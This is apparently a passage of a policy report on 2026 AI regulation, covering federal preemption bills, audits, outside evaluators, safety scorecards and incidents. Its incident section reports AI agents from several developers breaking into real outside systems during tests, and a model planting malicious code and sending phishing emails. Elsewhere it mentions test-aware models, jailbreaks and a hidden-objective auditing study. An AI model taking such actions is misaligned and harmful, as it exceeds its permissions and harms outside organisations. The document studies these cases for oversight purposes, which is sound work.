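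The FTC also proposed a policy statement on state AI laws in July 2026. Trump's December order had asked it to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business conduct displaces state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. This argument mainly targets laws against algorithmic discrimination. It would be much harder to use against SB 53, because publishing a safety framework doesn't make a model's answers less truthful. A policy statement also doesn't bind courts.

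### What the FRONTIER Act would leave to the states

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. One of them, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, admitted that the bill wasn't perfect but wanted something that could pass (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

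Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would prohibit states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect minors, and enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers. California's protections for whistleblowers at AI companies would probably survive too, because they fall outside the three areas. The bill's preemption is narrower than the June draft's, but it has no expiry date.

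The federal duties are stricter than California's in several ways. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and large developers would need a yearly compliance audit. Licensed organisations would also judge whether the biggest developers' safeguards were good enough. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million in California. State attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue developers under the federal law.

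The bill also defines large developers differently. Its revenue threshold is only $50 million over three years, if the company also spent at least $1 billion on AI in that time. A start-up that had trained a frontier model, spent $2 billion on AI and earned $60 million would have to publish a framework and hire an auditor under the FRONTIER Act. Its revenue would be far too small for the main duties in any of the three state laws to apply.

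However, states would lose the power to go further, even where the federal law requires nothing. The federal duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but section 9's limits on state laws cover every company that builds an AI model. If a small company trained a specialised biology model with a tenth of that computing power, it would have no federal duty to disclose its safety tests, and no state could require it to through a law aimed at AI developers. Newsom raised the danger of small, specialised models when he vetoed SB 1047. The bill would let the Commerce Department raise its thresholds as technology changed, but not lower them.

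Section 9 has no starting date of its own, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have at least a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire their first compliance auditors. Read literally, the bill could stop California from enforcing its framework rules long before the federal ones replaced them.

The meaning of "new" in section 9(b) is also unclear. California could argue that SB 53 doesn't impose new obligations because it has been in force since January 2026. The sponsors of section 9(b) plainly intended to displace SB 53, but a court would start with the words of the statute.

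The FRONTIER Act would also settle a dispute within the federal government. Only the Secretary of Commerce, using the emergency power in section 8, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Even the president would have no other way to do so, and the developer could demand a hearing within weeks. The June directive against Anthropic relied on export control law. Under the bill, a similar directive issued because of such a risk would be unenforceable, though officials could try to avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as espionage.

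### From a ceiling to a floor

By November 2026, some members of Congress were moving towards floor preemption, which overrides only state rules weaker than the federal rule. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to use floor preemption. Her new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

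On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, fines and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs described the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, a Utah Republican, praised the bill for leaving room for her state to set its own safeguards. Nine months earlier, the White House had opposed Utah's attempt to do that. The sponsors were still asking for advice on the text, so it is not yet known how they would define a stricter state rule.

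The November elections improved the prospects for a floor. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. To override a veto by Trump, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The FRONTIER Act and every other unfinished bill will expire when the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

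Jung argued in June that preemption would require a compromise between the parties even with all three branches of the federal government involved. The elections strengthen his argument, because neither the full preemption Republicans want nor the floor Democrats want can pass without support from the other party. Meanwhile, states can keep acting. Democrats took full control of six more state governments and won attorney general offices in five more states, including Texas and Ohio.

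### One audit under three kinds of law

An invented example shows what is at stake for a developer. A state requires a published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours, and a yearly independent audit. A new federal law requires a published framework and incident reports within 24 hours, but no audit. (The FRONTIER Act does require audits, so this is not that bill.)

| Developer's duty | No preemption | Full preemption | Floor preemption |
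|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Must satisfy both laws | Must satisfy the federal law | Must satisfy the federal law and anything stricter in the state law |
| Incident report | To the federal government in 24 hours and the state in 72 | To the federal government in 24 hours | To the federal government in 24 hours; the state's weaker deadline no longer applies |
| Yearly audit | Required | Not required | Required |

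Full preemption removes the state's audit requirement only if the federal law covers audits. If Congress preempted only state rules on incident reports, the state could probably still require audits. The subjects a preemption clause lists can therefore matter as much as whether it sets a ceiling or a floor.

Floor preemption keeps the audit, but if the state's 72-hour rule no longer applies, the developer may not have to send the state a report. Congress could fix this by requiring the federal agency to share the reports with states, as the FRONTIER Act would do for state attorneys general who ask.

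Rules are harder to compare when they differ in kind. Suppose a state requires a yearly audit with a public summary, and the federal government later places its own inspectors inside each developer but keeps their findings secret. The audit is less frequent and may be less thorough, but the public learns more from it, so a judge would have trouble deciding which rule is stricter. Congress could avoid the comparison by letting states add any duty that a developer can fulfil without breaking federal law. Developers would then have to accept the inspectors and pay for the audit.

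### The argument from cost and the argument from experiment

Technology companies want one national rulebook mainly because complying with many different ones is expensive. How expensive depends on whether the states accept each other's paperwork. If an audit costs $3 million and ten states accept the same report, the developer pays $3 million. If each state demands its own audit, the developer pays $30 million. That is 6% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but only 0.15% for one that earns $20 billion. (The cost of the audit is invented.)

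The cost argument is weak against the three frontier laws because their definitions and thresholds are so similar and their main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* also points out that much of SB 53 writes into law practices the companies already claim to follow. The argument is stronger against other state laws, such as California's AB 2013, which requires developers of any size, including start-ups and open-source developers, to publish summaries of their training data. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) gave this broad scope as a reason to preempt the law. A company also has to plan for laws that states haven't passed yet, which may not match the current three.

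The states' defenders answer with an argument that Justice Louis Brandeis made in 1932. A single state can try a new policy without risk to the rest of the country, and other states can learn from it. Illinois's audits seem like a good example, because nobody knows how well outsiders can audit a frontier developer, and Illinois will begin to find out in 2028. If Congress had banned state audits in 2025 and required none itself, no law would have tested this.

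But these are poor experiments in some ways. Three states that copied one template have mostly tested a single policy. They also lack a comparison group, because the same few companies operate in all three states. An audit for Illinois will examine the framework that covers a company's models everywhere, so researchers won't be able to compare audited developers in Illinois with unaudited ones in Ohio. Catastrophes are also too rare to show whether a law prevented any. And a state's mistakes can affect the rest of the country, since a bad rule in one large state can delay a product for everyone, and a dangerous model that one state fails to control can do harm in all of them.

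Illinois can still learn what audits cost, how often auditors find violations, and whether companies correct them. Congress would benefit from having that information before it writes a permanent national rule, which is a reason to let Illinois carry out its audits. Making other states accept the results would limit the cost. A federal floor could do both by providing that one audit satisfies every state that requires one.

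### One model, several countries

Countries can't preempt each other's laws, so a developer that operates in several of them has to find its own way to comply with all of their rules. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts that many frontier developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. In 2012, the legal scholar Anu Bradford named this tendency the "Brussels Effect", because companies often apply European rules worldwide when separate versions of a product would cost more.

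Some duties are easier to confine to one country than others. A developer usually trains a model once. If the EU makes it test the model for harmful manipulation, the results also apply to the same model in the US, so the developer gains little by ignoring them there. But a developer can easily hold a product back from one market. In 2024 Meta said it wouldn't release its next multimodal model, which could process images as well as text, in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Anthropic, by contrast, responded to an order about foreign users in June by cutting off all users.

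European and American duties mostly fit together. The EU's computing threshold is lower and has no minimum revenue, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations faces extra European duties but none under the three state laws. A developer that has written a framework for the EU's AI Office already has most of what it needs for California's, although it must publish the Californian one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an emerging consensus on safety frameworks, even though international meetings have shifted their focus from safety to investment and adoption.

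The rules differ more on incident reporting. If thieves copy a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and nobody gets hurt, the EU's Code of Practice gives a signatory five days to report the theft. SB 53 counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only when they lead to death or injury, so the developer may not have to tell California. The FRONTIER Act would require a report whether or not anyone is hurt. A developer can comply with all of these rules by following the broadest one and reporting the theft to every regulator.

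Two governments' rules conflict when one forbids what the other requires. Nearly all of the European Commission's officials are foreign nationals under American law. If the US government issued another order like the June directive and the Commission asked to evaluate the model, the developer might have to refuse and risk a European fine, or give the officials access and risk an American penalty. Withdrawing the model from Europe would limit the problem, but the Commission would learn less about a model that had worried the US government.

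China's main generative AI rules apply to services for the public in China and exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public. They don't use a computing threshold to identify the most dangerous models. A Chinese developer could also fall under New York's RAISE Act, which covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, but the law would be difficult to enforce against a company with no staff or assets there.

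The United States has influenced Chinese developers more through the supply of chips than through safety rules. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, Lau and colleagues report, and members of Congress were trying to add tighter export controls to the annual defence bill. Chip controls can slow Chinese developers, but they don't require them to test their models or report accidents.

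In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. The U.S. government called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither the talks nor the channel requires developers to do anything, but a warning about an escaped agent or a stolen model could be useful even to a government with different AI laws. American officials can only send such a warning if they know about the incident, and no general federal law requires frontier developers to report one. The reports required by state laws go to state officials in California, New York and Illinois.

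## Who checks whether companies follow the rules?

Frontier developers do most of the checking themselves and decide which outsiders may check again. The table compares the main kinds of check as of December 2026, along with two kinds of auditor that Illinois and California have planned for.

| Check | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Access | Publication | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
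| System card | Developer | Developer | Full | By the developer | Developer decides |
| UK AISI and CAISI | The government, if the developer agrees | Taxpayers | Models before release, some with reduced safeguards | Partial | Developer decides |
| METR, Apollo Research and similar evaluators | Developer | Donors or the developer | Models before release, usually for a few weeks at most | Often after the developer's review | Developer decides |
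| Embedded evaluators | Developer | Depends on the agreement | Continuing, similar to an employee's | Depends on the agreement | Developer decides |
| Illinois auditors (from 2028) | Developer | Developer | All material reasonably needed | Summary and redacted report | State can sue over a violation |
| California's verification organisations (criteria due by 2028) | Developer, if it wants one | Usually the developer | Depends on the agreement | No duty to publish the assessment | No set consequence |
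| Whistleblowers | Nobody | Nobody | What their work shows them | To officials; confidentiality agreements may limit the rest | State can investigate |
| Public scorecards | Their publishers | Mostly donors | Public documents and survey answers | In full | Bad publicity |

### What developers report about themselves

A system card, which some companies call a model card, describes a new model and the safety tests its developer ran. The developer starts its tests with more information than any outside checker has, but it also has a reason not to search thoroughly for problems, because a serious finding may delay its product.

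Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 is among the more detailed. To decide whether the model could automate AI research, the company looked for a sustained doubling in the pace at which its models improve, and found none. Its Responsible Scaling Officer also judged, from how staff used the model, that it was not close to replacing senior researchers. Outsiders could recalculate the first result if they had the right scores, but they could not repeat the officer's judgment.

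Other cards contain much less. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. For five of the companies, including xAI and Mistral, it found no reported tests of whether their flagship models can automate AI research. None of the nine had run a controlled trial to see whether people do better at dangerous tasks with help from its flagship model, though Anthropic had run one for an earlier model.

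Outsiders can at least check whether a company has published a model card. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

### Government testers

In May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had already run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers also supply versions with reduced safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do.

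Because these are agreements, their terms can change when the government changes. CAISI renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

The institutes can report a problem but can't require a company to fix it. In November 2024, they published a joint report on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released four weeks earlier. The American testers found that jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. The report had no formal consequences. Two years later, CAISI had stopped publishing its research. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private. They may have good reason, since a list of successful attacks would help attackers,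 but the public then can't tell whether the testers found anything worrying.

The institutes also work together through an international network that nine countries and the EU started in November 2024. In its first joint exercise, British, American and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone could download that model, so they didn't depend on a company for access. A third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and skill at cyberattacks. The testers learned that small choices in the test set-up could change a model's score. They were trying to make results comparable between countries, not checking whether any company had kept its promises.

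### Private evaluators, outside and inside the company

METR tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own and whether they might escape human control. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people who operate them. Developers invite these organisations to test their models, and often pay them.

METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free access to models. OpenAI named METR, CAISI and UK AISI as evaluators that had no financial ties to it and did not depend on it commercially. It didn't say the same of Apollo Research, Irregular or SecureBio, which also tested its GPT-5.5 model. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers and says payment never depends on the result. This removes the most obvious incentive to please the company, but an evaluator that hopes to test the next model still has a reason to avoid conflict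 with it.

Outside evaluators also get little time with the models. At both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the longest continuous access any of them had before release was between two and three weeks, and their queries were capped. OpenAI supplied a version of GPT-5.5 without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, while Google DeepMind only switched off the relevant safety filters on Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's outside tests ended after employees across the company had started using the model, too late to prevent any harm from that use.

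Outside evaluators of OpenAI's models may publish their own tests of a released model, but they need the company's approval to write about what they saw before release. METR has published under this arrangement and reported that OpenAI's redactions did not change its conclusions. Google DeepMind writes its own summary of outside evaluators' findings and has the final say on the text.

A developer may keep a bad result to itself. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify an outside authority when a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind says in its framework that it "aims" to share such information with governments where appropriate.

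Embedded evaluators could solve some of these problems. Someone who works inside a company for a year might learn that staff cancelled a test or that a manager ignored a warning, which a system card is unlikely to mention. Anthropic's embedded evaluators had begun work by November 2026. METR had already started a longer pilot at OpenAI, with regular assessments of automated research and loss of control. METR skipped a direct evaluation of GPT-5.5 partly because of this pilot and partly because it lacked the capacity.

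Inspectors can miss a lot even when they work inside a company. Dozens of federal bank examiners were working at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in its London office lost about $6 billion. Senate investigators found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the bank had withheld important information from its main regulator, which had also overlooked warning signs. AI evaluators lack those examiners' legal powers and have only the rights in their agreements. They may find it hard to insist on seeing anything if the company can end the agreement at any time and stop them from explaining why.

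### California's audit laws

An evaluator tries to find out what a model can do, while an auditor checks whether a company follows a defined set of rules. Illinois will require audits of whether developers follow their own frameworks, so a company with a useless framework could pass.

California passed two laws in September 2026 to create a more reliable audit profession. AB 1405 gives the state until January 2029 to open a public register of AI auditors. From then on, anyone who sells an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with the state's AI laws must be registered, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors can't review their own work, negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, or have a financial interest that would compromise their independence. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit,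 but legislators dropped that rule.

The auditor must list any important gaps in the evidence it received. Otherwise, a company could get a clean report by withholding awkward documents. However, the report goes to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the law, and members of the public and employees can report misconduct.

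SB 813 gives the same state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. These auditors may charge market rates but can't accept payment that depends on the result. The agency must also convene working groups on standards that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers don't have to hire one of these organizations, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, also describes the scheme as voluntary.

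A developer gains rather little by volunteering for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Under an early version of the bill, by contrast, a court would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

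California will have a register of auditors even though SB 53 still requires no audit. Illinois's audits begin a year before that register opens, and an auditor who works only under Illinois law probably won't have to register in California.

### Employees who report problems

An employee may know about a broken promise that outside checks would miss. SB 53 requires disclosure and also protects whistleblowers (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues if they reasonably believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. An engineer in another part of the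 company has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking and so may not cover a report about a dangerous but legal decision.

Company policies vary. The Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published whistleblower policies, and its reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise the company). In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of their shares if they refused to sign such a promise. Under public pressure, OpenAI dropped the provision and released former employees from it. But regulators can't rely on whistleblowers, because each case depends on what one person happens to see and is willing to risk.

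### What the public scores measure

Researchers without special access can still compare what companies promised with what they disclose. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. They divided the commitments into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that each company met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 of them scored zero.

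A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence of protection. The weights may still be hard to steal, since a company may have good reasons to keep its defences secret. The study is fairly strong evidence that companies failed to show they had kept their promises, but much weaker evidence that they broke them.

The Future of Life Institute's index is broader. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas and surveyed the nine companies, five of which responded. Seven experts graded the companies, though not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the area scores. The table shows the overall scores and those for three of the six areas, on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

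| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
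| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The institute admits that it can't verify the companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. Some indicators also reflect its own priorities. For example, companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a statement it organised against building superintelligence. Mistral may rank last partly because of its secrecy, since it signed the EU's Code of Practice and can send its framework to the AI Office privately.

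The most solid finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Anyone can confirm this without relying on the grades by comparing old and new documents. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took it as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. The changes show that the rules became weaker, but they don't show how well companies follow them.

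SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates the frameworks in more detail. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it scored twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from industries where accidents can kill many people. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices already in use would have scored 52%, so even the leaders could improve a good deal by copying each other. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, and the reviewers who graded frameworks for the Future of Life Institute relied partly on its indicators and evidence.

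A framework rating can identify gaps in a company's written safety plan, but it can't show whether the company followed the plan. To learn that, someone has to see what the company did with a particular model.

### Why overlapping checks can be reliable

All of these checks can fail, but a system with unreliable parts may still be reliable. Martin Landau, whose work Chisholm used in his study of Bay Area transit, made this argument in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He took the idea from engineering, where designers install spare parts so that a machine keeps working when one fails. If two parts do the same job and fail independently, the job goes undone only when both fail. Landau applied this to overlap between government agencies, which reformers at the time treated as waste. He thought American government already had this design, with its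 separate branches and its layers of federal and state authority.

Suppose developers' new models contain 1,000 dangerous flaws, and each check misses 20% of them. If the checks are independent, each one catches 80% of the flaws the earlier checks missed. After three checks, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the flaws remain undetected, or about 8.

Now suppose that half of each check's misses come from a blind spot that all the checks share. Each check still misses 200 of the 1,000 flaws, but 100 of these are the same for every check. Each also misses 100 of the other 900, or one in nine, independently of the other checks. After three checks, the share of flaws still undetected is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 10.1%.

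| Number of checks | Flaws missed by all, if independent | Flaws missed by all, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 40 | 111 |
| 3 | 8 | 101 |
| 4 | 2 | 100 |

When three checks share a blind spot, a fourth of the same kind catches almost nothing more. A much worse check can be more useful if it works differently. If it misses half of all flaws, but its misses are unrelated to the blind spot, it cuts the 101 remaining flaws to about 51.

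Finding a flaw also helps only if somebody fixes it. Three independent checks find 992 of the 1,000 flaws. If developers fix 90% of those, 99 known flaws remain, plus the 8 that nobody found. That is slightly worse than if the checks shared a blind spot but developers fixed every flaw found. Better follow-up could therefore help as much as better testing, and most of the checks in the first table leave follow-up to the developer.

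Extra checks can cause problems too. If three independent testers each wrongly flag 10% of safe models, and one flag is enough to delay a release, developers will have to delay about 27% of their safe models. People may also work less carefully when they know that others will check, and managers who feel protected by backup systems may take more risks. Scott Sagan described both problems in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a study of security at nuclear sites. Similarly, a developer could release a model early because UK AISI and Apollo Research had tested it, while both testers assumed that the developer had examined it more thoroughly.

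### How independent the checks are

Nobody has measured how much the blind spots of AI checks overlap, so the 50% in the example is only an assumption. But the checks have a lot in common.

Testers share methods. According to evidence the Future of Life Institute collected, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all used Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, while Google DeepMind used METR's research tasks and the METR software for running them. Common tests make models easier to compare, which is also the purpose of the institutes' joint exercises. But if a test measures the wrong skill, everyone who relies on it makes the same mistake. A model that can detect when it is being tested is a more worrying source of shared error, because it might mislead the developer, a government institute and a private evaluator in the same way.

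The developers also share contractors. Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, and Irregular and SecureBio both worked on the OpenAI and Meta models. Some concentration is hard to avoid because only a few organisations can do this work well, but it means an error in Apollo's tests for deception could affect three of the largest developers at once.

Above all, outside testers depend on the developer to give them the model it will release. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release. The model card did not mention them. These changes were probably harmless, but if a developer made a larger change after testing, every outside result would apply to a model the public never used, and adding more testers wouldn't fix that.

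Whistleblowers and embedded evaluators can notice a late change, a cancelled test or a misleading claim without having to get the model to reveal anything. This makes them more valuable than one might expect from so few people, as long as they can report what they see to someone with the power to act.

An experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of how much access matters. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The experiment was very small, with four teams and one model, but most outside evaluators have access similar to the fourth team's. In their survey answers about access, none of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reported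 letting an outside evaluator examine a model's weights before release.

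## What did the incidents of 2026 show about who sees the whole picture?

In 2026, AI agents from at least four developers broke into outside computer systems that were not meant to be targets. Most of the agents were being tested on their hacking skills at the time, so the developers had records of what the agents did. Several developers still took weeks or months to notice the break-ins. These cases are useful for judging oversight because many of the dates are public.

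### Who knew, and when

The table gives the Medicare dates in Australian time. A dash means that there is no known date.

| Case | Break-in | Developer finds out | Victim finds out | A government finds out | Public finds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, by itself | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 16 July (OpenAI's role: 21 July) |
| OpenAI agent, Australian Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Email sent 10 September | Same email, as the victim was a government agency | 24 September |
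| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | 24 July | Notices sent 27 July | – | 30 July |
| Meta model, one outside service | – | – | – | – | Early August |
| Google model, three companies | May | – | – | – | September |

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, caught the intruder on its own and reported it to law enforcement. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

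One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to help cancel some Hugging Face credentials found in its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI then realised the two companies were investigating the same attack, according to Willison in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The FBI knew of the break-in before OpenAI did, according to a Reuters report that Paganini (2026) summarises in *Reuters*.

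Some OpenAI staff had seen parts of the problem much earlier. In late May an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

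The Medicare case took longer, and the Australian government has published nearly 100 pages of emails and texts about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to break the delay into stages. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June (18 June in California). OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after searching billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

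The email came 83 days after the break-in. OpenAI took up to 54 days to learn of the break-in, then at least 29 more to tell Australia. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Sam Altman about a week before the email arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the break-in when they met.

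Another nine days passed inside the Australian government. Services Australia's staff saw the email on 11 September and told the country's digital intelligence agency on the 15th. The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute heard on the 19th. The agency had rated the incident's impact "low", and its security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had good grounds to complain about OpenAI's delay, but his own officials also showed little urgency about telling the public.

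Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 past test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. By the next day it had found break-ins at three organisations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Two of the organisations didn't know until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published the report.

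Meta confirmed its case only after The Information reported it, according to CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. The press also reported another OpenAI case first. In early September, Reuters linked the company's agents to the May takeover of a German website, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Very little is public about Google's case. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* ("OpenAI's AI agent hacked an Australian government site"), an article on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, describes a Gemini model that entered three companies' systems during a security test in May. It says people regard this as the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's earliest case was in April.

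### One contractor, three developers

Several of these cases came from tests with the same contractor, Irregular, a startup with offices in Israel and the United States. They include all three of Anthropic's break-ins, Meta's, and one more at OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). OpenAI disclosed its case on 4 August. Its models had broken into a real website that shared a name with the fictional company in the test.

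The Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI's own test environment, and the Medicare agent was doing research on health spending, so neither involved Irregular. It is not known whether Irregular ran Google's test.

Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. It had told its models that they had no internet access, when in fact they did. But a source told Axios that the test environment had internet access to make the results realistic, according to *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Irregular stressed that no model had escaped from a sealed environment and that it had no "current open issues".

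A regulator almost certainly could not have spotted the pattern before late July. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the internet access until Anthropic's review, so neither could have reported it earlier. After Anthropic contacted Irregular on 27 July, Irregular was in the best position to check its other customers' tests. But California's reporting duty, for example, applies to the developers of frontier models, not their contractors.

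The European Commission's AI Office came closest to having the necessary reach, because all three developers offer models in Europe. But its powers to demand documents began on 2 August, and it would have needed a reason to ask about a testing contractor. CAISI and UK AISI had no right to Irregular's logs.

UK AISI also had an incident. In one of its tests, which allowed internet access, Anthropic's Mythos 5 planted malicious code in a real software project and sent phishing emails to real developers, The Record reported. UK AISI then worked with the code-sharing site GitHub to warn the affected users.

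Journalists eventually connected the Irregular cases. Semafor had done so by 7 August, two weeks after Anthropic's discovery. On 10 August the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, listed the three developers together in its public incident monitor, under the title *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026). The summary was AI-generated, and the OECD has no power over any of the companies.

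### Which incidents had to be reported

The reporting rules differ in what counts as an incident as well as in how quickly a company must report it.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient | Did it cover Hugging Face? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; stolen weights or loss of control, if someone dies or is hurt; some deception of the developer by its model | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | No, according to that office |
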